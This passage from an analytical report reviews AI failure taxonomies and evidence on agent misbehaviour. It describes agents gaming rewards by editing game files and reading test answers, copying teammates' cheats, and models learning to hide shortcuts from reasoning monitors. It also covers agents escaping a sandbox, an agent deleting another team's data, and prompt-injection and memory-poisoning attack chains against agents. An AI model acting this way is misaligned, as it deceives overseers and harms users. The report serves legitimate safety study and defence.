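They measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gold score R followed one formula when they generated n answers and kept the one with the best proxy score ("best-of-n"), and another when they used reinforcement learning:

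Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them further before the gold score began to fall. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 would lower the gold score to about 1.16, even though the chosen answer would have a higher proxy score.

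Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This was a much more exact forecast than anyone could make from the category alone. But a designer has to get α and β from experiments on the kind of system in question. The researchers attributed the fall in the gold score mostly to the extremal variant. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial variant, and warned that the curves might not hold once models were capable of it.

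*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall in quality than for this particular formula.

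Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their experiments the rule explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. It implies steeply diminishing returns: going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. It also gives designers some usable advice, which is to let K grow no faster than the logarithm of the data.

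In all these experiments the scorer was fixed, and the model could influence its score only through its answers. An agent with a command line may be able to open the scorer's files.

### Cheating by agents in 2025 and 2026

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, asked language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. It edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Nine years before the experiment, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described a very similar case, in which an agent playing a board game tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

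The widest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
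| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but they can't explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the highest and lowest rates. Someone who knew only the category would have had the same warning about every model in the table.

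Gray Swan also uses the term more broadly than Amodei and colleagues did. In one of its cases, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion did free the space, so under the categories of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" this looks more like a side effect.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how hard investigators look. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every trace. Of the successful runs, 37.1% involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. The figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs and Kouremetis's is a share of successful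 runs. But NIST warned that its tool could miss cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute treats its rates as lower bounds. All five leading models the institute tested cheated at some point. When its researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports.

The 2016 list did not anticipate cheating that spreads from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour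 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and its reasons still look sound. The failure itself was already known. The paper mentions game-playing agents that exploited glitches, and an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio picking up a nearby computer. The paper also predicted that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would not be inclined to stop. Vaid's results are at least consistent with that prediction. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

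The forecast is less accurate as a simple trend, because newer models can cheat less often than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less often than Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon cheats far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The category described the failure years before it became a practical problem for people using agents, and one of its examples came close to the chess case. But a designer could not have learned from it how often a given model would cheat, or whether the model would edit a file, look up the answer or copy a teammate.

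### Which remedies worked

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten remedies for reward hacking and called them preliminary. One was to combine several rewards, on the theory that several are harder to game than one. Researchers have tried this with groups of reward models, and Aouad and colleagues report that it can reduce overoptimisation. But as Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out, some bad behaviour may score well on all the rewards at once.

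*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggested trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does something very similar by planting detectable hacks in a standard set of programming tasks. This removes much of the need for a person or another model to judge whether an agent cheated. However, trip wires mainly detect cheating, and a capable agent might recognise the planted weakness and cheat somewhere else, as the 2016 paper warned.

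The paper also recommended careful engineering, including sandboxing the agent away from its reward signal. This is sensible, but sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

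"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not list the easiest remedy, which is to tell the agent not to cheat, because agents in 2016 could not be instructed that way. Kouremetis tried two versions of such an instruction. The stricter one took a few lines to list forbidden actions and warn that cheating meant automatic failure, and cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more often after an instruction, but each attempted only 23 tasks per version, so a few unlucky runs could explain the increase.

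Rejecting a cheat after it happens is less effective when other agents can see the cheat. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when a label marked it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

A penalty can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

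If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that was not used in any product, but the comparison makes the penalty a likely cause.

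The idea of reward hacking is at its most useful here. The words in a model's reasoning are a proxy for what the model does, so penalising the words can train the model to change them rather than what it does. A designer who understood Goodhart's law could have foreseen this without running the experiment. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

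The category has a mixed record on the test of remedy. Several changes reduce cheating, but none of the ones described here eliminates it. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those developers have probably found something that helps. But the scores don't show what the two companies changed, or whether the 2016 list influenced those changes. Other researchers are studying which training conditions favour reward-seeking.

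### What became of the other four problems

Objectives that rule out side effects have proved hard to write. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, but saw that it would then try to stop people from changing anything. They also considered penalising its power to affect things, which might lead it to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, standard agents learned to earn the visible reward and failed the tasks where that reward left something out, because nothing in their design dealt with the omission. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports some progress with inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats its stated objective as incomplete.

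Side effects have become a common complaint now that agents work on people's computers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and labels 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 6.0% as reward hacking. These shares may not reflect how often each failure occurs, because the reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a rigged test. Coverage is also incomplete even with fourteen categories, since 43.1% of the reports are labeled "other misalignment", though some of these also have a more specific label.

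Work on oversight produced reward models, which are now standard. They roughly follow one of the 2016 proposals, which was to train a model to predict the reward from a limited number of human judgements. Reward models made it practical to train language models on human preferences. But Gao and colleagues found that a language model can overoptimise them, so a remedy for one problem on the list led to new cases of another, reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that easily evaluated approximations make reward hacking worse.

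The meaning of "safe exploration" has changed somewhat. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the term for avoiding damage while an agent is learning, such as a cleaning robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The nearest label in the collection of user reports, "excessive exploration" (2.3%), describes agents that people were already using for real work.

Distribution shift is still a problem, but it is hard to separate from reward hacking. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned from its training examples that longer answers are better. A language model optimised against it writes longer and longer answers, until they are so long that the rule no longer holds. This is both reward hacking by the language model and distribution shift for the reward model. The choice of label may not matter much in practice, because a sensible designer would respond to either by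 collecting more human judgements of very long answers.

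## What did Microsoft's lists of failure modes change?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt only with accidents. In the two years to late 2019, researchers published more than 200 papers on deliberate attacks against machine learning systems, and engineers and lawyers were struggling to keep up. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft and Harvard put attacks and accidents in a single list. They wanted it to change engineering practice as well as educate people.

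Microsoft lists 11 intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, and six unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional failures include reward hacking and side effects, which were both on the 2016 list.

| Failure | What happens | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Perturbation attack | An attacker alters an input to get the answer they want | No |
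| Poisoning attack | An attacker corrupts the training data | No |
| Model inversion | An attacker uses careful queries to recover private data | No |
| Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | An attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | An attacker gets the system to do a task its makers never intended | No |
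| Physical adversarial example | An attacker makes an object, such as patterned glasses, that fools the system | No |
| Malicious provider | The supplier of a model recovers the customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | An attacker tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor | A supplier trains the model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | Yes |
| Software dependencies | An attacker exploits an ordinary bug in the surrounding software | Yes |
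| **Unintentional** | | |
| Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from the one the designer meant | Not given |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Not given |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt to a new environment | Not given |
| Natural adversarial example | An input that nobody has altered fools the system | Not given |
| Common corruption | Tilted, zoomed or noisy images confuse the system | Not given |
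| Incomplete testing | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions | Not given |

### A poisoned dose and a moved pool of lava

Each attack is supposed to have three further fields, and the poisoning row has all three. In its main example, researchers attacked a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs. Making 8% of the training samples malicious changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

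One field records whether the attack compromises confidentiality (only authorised people can see the system's data and model), integrity (only they can modify the system) or availability (they can use it when they need to). Poisoning compromises integrity. Another field records what the attacker has to know. A "white-box" attacker knows the algorithm or has the model's code, while a "black-box" attacker can only send queries and observe the responses. Siva Kumar and colleagues label poisoning black-box. That label fits their second example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with Twitter users, better than the warfarin model, where someone had to get false records into the training data.

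The remaining field records whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. A poisoner doesn't have to, since anyone with a Twitter account could talk to Tay. This is probably the most useful field for a designer, because seven of the 11 attacks are marked "no", and a team that relied only on passwords and permissions would be exposed to all seven.

The row for distributional shift contains much less information. Its example comes from the *AI Safety Gridworlds* games, where two agents learned to reach a goal without touching lava. When researchers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it. The row's only other entry, under the type of compromise, is "Safety of the system". All six accidents have this entry, so it can't help a designer tell them apart. The row also gives no indication of how large a change is dangerous or which systems are most sensitive to it.

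The attack half has gaps too. Only the first four attacks are labeled black-box or white-box. For software dependencies, the note on access describes a trusted party misusing its position, but in the example, an adversary who could be a stranger sends a corrupt image.

### Effects at Microsoft and elsewhere

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to give developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. To study how people would use their list, they tried an early version on teams across Microsoft and on 23 outside partners, as well as standards bodies and governments, but they did not test agreement. Developers and lawyers often mapped the new failures onto familiar software attacks such as data theft, so the published version tries to explain how they differ.

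The list was also meant to have "tangible engineering outcomes". Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its Security Development Lifecycle, the process its teams follow to build secure software, across the whole company. The list came with a threat-modelling guide and a "bug bar". Engineers use the guide before release to work out who might attack a system and how. Incident responders use the bug bar to rate the severity of machine learning vulnerabilities on the same scale as ordinary ones, with ratings such as critical or important. A team building the warfarin model might read the poisoning row, then use the guide to discover that outsiders could add training records. If someone reported the same vulnerability after release, responders could use the bug bar to decide how urgent it was.

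The list prescribes no technical remedies, on the grounds that defences depend too much on the particular system and the threats it faces. That is reasonable, but it means the categories alone cannot pass the test of remedy. Any improvement would have to come from the guide, or from engineers thinking harder about their own system.

It is hard to tell how much Microsoft's practice improved. The claims about it come from Microsoft itself, and they differ between the two published versions of the list. In one, Microsoft says that every one of its engineers building machine learning systems now has a threat model to use before deployment. In the other, it says only that data scientists and security engineers share the taxonomy's language, which lets them model threats "more effectively". Neither version compares the number of failures before and after the change.

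Microsoft's later practice is at least consistent with the claims. Its AI Red Team attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the team described 80 operations covering 100 products since 2021. But Microsoft set up the team in 2018, the year before it published the list, so the testing might have happened without it. The figures also come from a Microsoft white paper, so they are weak as independent evidence.

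The list's influence is easier to trace outside the company. In 2020 Microsoft worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became MITRE ATLAS. Microsoft describes that project as codifying "the security failures in AI systems". The project therefore continued the half of the 2019 list that covers attacks, but not the half that covers accidents.

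### Rows of different kinds

In December 2019, someone shared the list on the System Safety mailing list. Pai (2019) replied in *Failure Modes in ML* that many entries were failures of a software component, while others were faults in the process of developing one and could cause its failures. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

Incomplete testing is the clearest case. The list's example is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is a more realistic problem than an attacker tampering with the sign. The failure would be a self-driving car then driving straight through the junction. The missing test explains why nobody found the weakness sooner, but running it would not have made the car stop.

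The same criticism applies to most of the attack half, which names what an attacker does and describes the resulting failure only in the examples. A wrong dose of warfarin could result from poisoned training data, an altered patient record or a bug in a software library. Naming causes is useful to a security team, which can block them, but less helpful to a hospital that has noticed some odd doses and wants to know which entry explains them.

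The row for "natural adversarial examples" describes how researchers find the failure more than what the failure is. Its definition refers to hard negative mining, a way of searching for inputs that a model gets wrong.

Several rows also overlap. Suppose a car's vision system, developed and tested only in clear weather, misses a pedestrian in fog. This is a distributional shift because the weather has changed, a common corruption because fog is one of the examples given for that row, and incomplete testing because the system was never tested in fog. Among the attacks, patterned glasses that fool a face recognition system are a physical adversarial example and arguably also a perturbation attack. The description of backdoors begins by comparing them to supply chain attacks. The lists give no rule for choosing between rows, so people would probably disagree about many such cases.

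The general definition of an unintentional failure, which calls the outcome "formally correct", doesn't fit all the failures listed under it either. Reward hacking is formally correct in that the system does earn the reward, but a vision system that misses a pedestrian is wrong, unless "formally correct" only means that the program ran as written.

### The same weakness with and without an attacker

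Dividing failures by intent can separate problems that a designer would want to consider together. In one of the perturbation attacks on the list, added noise makes a model read a normal X-ray as abnormal. A faulty scanner could also add noise, but that would count as a common corruption. The hospital would see the same wrong diagnosis in both cases, and might not be able to tell from the image whether anyone had tampered with it. The designer might also start by making the model less sensitive to noise in both cases.

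The two cases still need different amounts of protection. A model that copes with 99% of ordinary noise may be good enough for a faulty scanner, because the scanner's noise isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses. An attacker looks for the noise that the model handles worst, and can succeed by using only patterns from the remaining 1%.

Some attacks have no accidental equivalent. Researchers copied a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML by sending it 1,150 queries in ten minutes, which nobody would do by mistake. Limiting the number of queries might slow down someone copying a model, but it would not help a car in fog. Designers therefore have reason to ask about intent, but they would do better to identify the weakness first and then ask whether anyone would want to exploit it.

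### The 2025 taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a second list, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, for AI agents in April 2025. To compile it, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested agents, reviewed their code, consulted teams across Microsoft and interviewed outside developers. They also tried to anticipate systems that did not exist yet, so the list is partly a forecast.

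Microsoft's white paper on AI agents divides failures into security and safety failures, and no longer by intent. Security failures damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, and safety failures harm users or society. The paper also labels each failure "novel" if it occurs only with agents, or "existing" if it occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. It lists 16 security failures and 11 safety failures, and ten of the 27 are novel.

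Most of the security failures still involve an attacker. One exception is "excessive agency". In the example, a manager asks an agent how to help an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. "Misinterpretation of instructions" is a safety failure. A user discussing one record in a database tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) traces both failures to agents' tendency to go ahead when they are uncertain. A designer could address both by having the agent ask first, although the taxonomy puts them under different headings.

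Each of the ten novel failures comes with a note on the kind of system in which it is likely to occur. This nearly meets the test of prediction. For example, unfair treatment of users is likely where an agent has to balance competing priorities and nobody has told it how. An agent managing calendars for a global company might favour staff in the United States and leave colleagues elsewhere with meetings at night. A designer could check a specification for this problem before anyone built the system.

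The notes on security are less specific. All six novel security failures are likely in "multi-agent systems", with some further conditions, and all six have the same six possible effects, from user harm to denial of service. A designer planning a multi-agent system would learn that many things could go wrong but not which to worry about most. Bryan and colleagues accept that some failures will not apply to some systems, but they give no probabilities, so nobody can count the false alarms properly.

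Microsoft's researchers also describe and measure one failure in an e-mail assistant that could decide for itself what to remember. They sent it an ordinary-looking message containing an instruction to forward certain confidential replies to an outside address, and the assistant stored the instruction. It then forwarded the replies in four of ten test cases. In the other six, it had not checked its memory before answering. When the researchers told it to check its memory before every reply, it forwarded the confidential replies more than 80% of the time.

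The test used only ten messages, but the mechanism is clear enough to be useful. A change that would normally make the assistant better at its job also made the attack more reliable. The assistant still handled unrelated messages correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Bryan and colleagues suggest authenticating information before the assistant stores it in memory and checking memories before the assistant acts on them, but they report no tests of either change.

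Others besides Microsoft now call this failure memory poisoning. In a later post on such attacks, Microsoft notes that MITRE ATLAS has an entry with the same name.

### What a year of testing found

Microsoft published version 2 in June 2026, after a year of attacking agents that were already in use. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the findings confirmed some of the earlier predictions, disproved others and revealed failures nobody had anticipated.

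Testing confirmed some of version 1's warnings. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reports that Pete Bryan, who led the work on version 1, considered four problems most immediate in May 2025: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and weaknesses in human approval steps. Testers later exploited the weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. They also often found prompt injection and memory poisoning, frequently together. Version 1 had described prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure for agents, and it was the testers' most reliable way to gain access.

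Three of the four predictions were therefore correct. Agent compromise is difficult to score because its definition covers any agent that takes on an attacker's instructions, so a successful prompt injection could count as one. The three correct predictions were also easier to make, because Version 1 classed all three as existing failures and predicted that these known weaknesses would matter more once the systems could act. The six novel security failures would have been a harder test, but Microsoft's summary of its findings gives no frequencies for them.

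Some indirect evidence suggests that groups of agents fail in ways that single agents don't. Microsoft tested an internal platform on which more than 100 agents acted for different people, and observed four risks that arise only at the network level. A single agent's reliability did not predict how the network behaved.

Two of the failures that version 1 missed proved important. In "session context contamination", something an attacker introduces early in a long session biases the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. Most of the systems had no way to detect it. In "capability disclosure", an agent reveals details of how it works, such as which tools it has. The testers could often get this information just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on it.

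Microsoft's announcement doesn't name the predictions that were falsified. Those could be more useful to a designer than the confirmed ones, since each might be a failure that needs less attention. The announcement also doesn't make clear what "falsified" means. The testers may have tried an attack and failed, succeeded without doing much damage, or found that hardly anyone builds the kind of system the attack requires.

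Even the confirmed predictions need some caution, because Microsoft's red team both made the forecasts and did the testing, and testers tend to try the attacks they expect to work. The announcement describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving counts. It shows that skilled attackers can cause these failures in real products, but not how often the failures happen to ordinary users.

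### Seven more categories

The additions also test version 1's coverage. Microsoft itself relates goal hijacking and plugin abuse to entries in that version. The other matches in the last column are looser.

| New in version 2 | What happens | Nearest entry in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A tool or template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Tool compromise |
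| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or false permissions, and another agent accepts the claim | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent | Prompt injection |
| Session context contamination | Early input biases later decisions | Memory poisoning |
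| Plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools | Tool compromise |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals how it works | None |

Version 1, read generously, already covered six of the seven new failure modes. That count includes visual attacks, which Microsoft considers to have no meaningful precedent in version 1. But Microsoft's description of them includes images containing prompt injections, so at least some would have fitted. The old headings were too broad to describe most of the new cases well. For example, Microsoft added goal hijacking because "agent compromise" did not distinguish how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants the agent to do.

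Microsoft made much of the revision in response to new technology. The Model Context Protocol became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and software related to it had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products, and open-source agents such as OpenClaw spread quickly. A list based on a system's components will need revising whenever those components change, and Microsoft expects to keep updating this one.

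Unlike the 2019 list, the agent taxonomy includes remedies. Version 1 has seven general areas of advice, such as giving each agent its own identity and isolating it from systems it doesn't need. Some of the advice in version 2 is closely tied to a category. For trust escalation, every agent should have to prove its identity cryptographically, and no agent should gain permissions just by claiming a role. For session contamination, designers should limit how much outside material can influence a session. These changes are sensible and follow from the categories, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much any of them reduces failures.

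Microsoft advises designers to ask of each category whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would catch it. The taxonomy then provides questions, but the designer still has to do most of the predicting. Such a list may not be able to offer more, though knowing the categories was not enough for the students in the vending machine study.

All seven additions concern attacks. If Microsoft removed nothing, there are now 23 security failures and still 11 safety failures. A red team is not well placed to find accidents, but other people have been reporting many. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, summarises a study by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, who collected 6,623 failures from Reddit posts about agents and sorted them into 23 types. The study's central point is that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's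 expectations about how to do it.

At least one of version 1's accident predictions has nearly come true outside Microsoft. Bryan and colleagues imagined an agent that must add entries to a database, runs short of storage, and deletes existing entries to make room. Gray Swan's case of the agent that deleted another team's file is very similar. Version 1 lists this failure as novel because it had not appeared in chatbots, but the vase-breaking robot of 2016 was already an example of much the same error.

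## What does MITRE ATLAS tell someone designing an AI system?

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a much larger successor to the attack half of Microsoft's 2019 list. ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which, according to Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS*, was meant to present attacks on machine learning in a style that security analysts already knew from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It was therefore meant for people who defend systems, and someone who is still designing one has to adapt it a little.

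*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains that ATT&CK describes attacks at several levels of detail. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version. A procedure is one instance, down to the commands the attacker typed. In a burglary, getting into the house would be a tactic, going through a window would be a technique, and forcing the kitchen window with a screwdriver would be a procedure.

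ATLAS has the same levels. It also links techniques to mitigations, which are general countermeasures, and includes case studies that break an attack into steps and match the steps to techniques.

The catalogue has grown quickly. In October 2021, MITRE (2021) listed 30 techniques and had imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The later counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog, and the data file MITRE (2026) released in May 2026.

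| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The number of techniques has more than tripled while the number of tactics has hardly changed, so designers may find the tactics easier to use. Questions such as how an attacker would get in or take data out will still apply when today's techniques are out of date.

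Some of the growth comes from more people contributing. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 companies. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

### How good the evidence is

Criminals have used some of these techniques, while others have only worked in a laboratory. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity grades:

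- Feasible: it has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

MITRE's release notes do not give the share of techniques in each maturity grade. Website users can filter the matrix by maturity, which could help a small team decide what to look at first.

The grades can mislead a designer who reads them as probabilities. A technique becomes "realized" after a single theft, while one that red teams use every week can remain "demonstrated". MITRE itself has used maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". That may be reasonable for a system already in use, but a product that will reach customers in two years could well face attacks that are now graded only "feasible".

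### One attack, step by step

In February 2026 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could take control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its user's own computer and accounts. MITRE (2026) summarises the attack in its investigation of OpenClaw. Using the tactics and techniques in ATLAS, one could lay it out like this:

| What happens | Tactic | Technique |
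|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a malicious page | Initial access | Drive-by compromise |
| Hidden text imitates the markers that structure the agent's instructions, and the agent runs a tool without approval | Execution | Indirect prompt injection, then tool invocation |
| The tool adds the attacker's instructions to the agent's future prompts | Persistence | Context poisoning |
| The attacker sends new commands from a remote server | Command and control | (the result of the earlier steps) |

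Laying out an attack this way shows a designer several places to stop it. The designer could keep an agent that has read the hidden text from running the tool, or keep one that has run the tool from altering its future prompts. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy would put most of this attack under one or two headings, such as prompt injection or memory poisoning, which makes the intermediate steps harder to see.

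The third row is debatable because adding to an agent's future prompts could also count as modifying its configuration, which MITRE's investigation lists under a different tactic, evading defences. *A Graph-Based Approach* makes the same point about ATT&CK, where related techniques often use the same low-level operations, so an action seen on its own could belong to more than one technique.

### Steps that many attacks share

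MITRE looked at three other OpenClaw cases from the same ten days. In one, a researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet, read passwords for connected services from a configuration file, and got full control of the agent's container by chatting with the agent. In another, researchers uploaded an add-on, or "skill", containing a hidden malicious prompt, and exploited weaknesses in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy. The skill reached over 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the third, clicking a link let an attacker change the agent's settings, escape its sandbox and run commands on the user's computer.

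MITRE drew the attack paths as a graph and looked for techniques that recurred. The common ones were prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

A defence at a shared step can block several attacks at once, perhaps including some that nobody has tried. In three of the four cases, the attacker got the agent to act by giving it text, so a filter for malicious text might have helped. Such a filter would probably have missed the link attack, which used a forged web request. But all four attacks ended with the attacker able to run commands, so tighter limits on what the agent could run would have reduced the damage in every case.

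The configuration step is perhaps the most instructive. OpenClaw could ask its user to confirm an action, but an intruder who had carried out the link attack could turn that confirmation off in the settings. A designer might conclude that safeguards should be kept where neither the agent nor anyone controlling it can change them. Designers could easily miss this lesson in a list that treats each attack separately.

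The graph supports only tentative conclusions. It covers just four cases, all the work of security researchers, so the recurring steps may partly reflect what researchers like to look for. The labels are also broad. Almost any serious attack on an agent involves getting it to use a tool, so "tool invocation" would be a shared step even if the attacks differed in their details.

MITRE reports seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but also says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. At least five of the techniques in its table had been in ATLAS since September 2025, including context poisoning and modifying an agent's configuration. ATLAS had entries for all three common steps about four months before the first OpenClaw case, so a developer who checked a design against the catalogue that autumn would have been warned about each step.

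It is less clear that developers do this in time. OpenClaw's community organised its threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), around ATLAS, but the draft dates from 4 February 2026, the day after the last of the four cases. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for this kind of work, though it rates the framework only as worth assessing. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) explains that, in the firm's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

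MITRE's table of remedies for OpenClaw has gaps. For context poisoning, MITRE suggests measures including protecting the agent's memory, separating its components, keeping logs and restricting permissions. For three techniques, including modifying the agent's configuration, the entry is "Still Under Investigation". So in February 2026 a designer could learn that configuration changes mattered, but not what MITRE recommended doing about them.

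Even where ATLAS lists a mitigation, someone still has to work out how to build it into a system. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) converts the links between techniques and mitigations into rules that a computer can check against evidence about a system. The researchers had to specify separately what evidence would count, because the mitigations don't refer to any particular technology. For example, "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" is sensible advice, but it doesn't define untrusted data or specify which tools to restrict. MITRE's OpenClaw report also doesn't measure how much any mitigation reduces attacks.

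### Does ATLAS predict anything?

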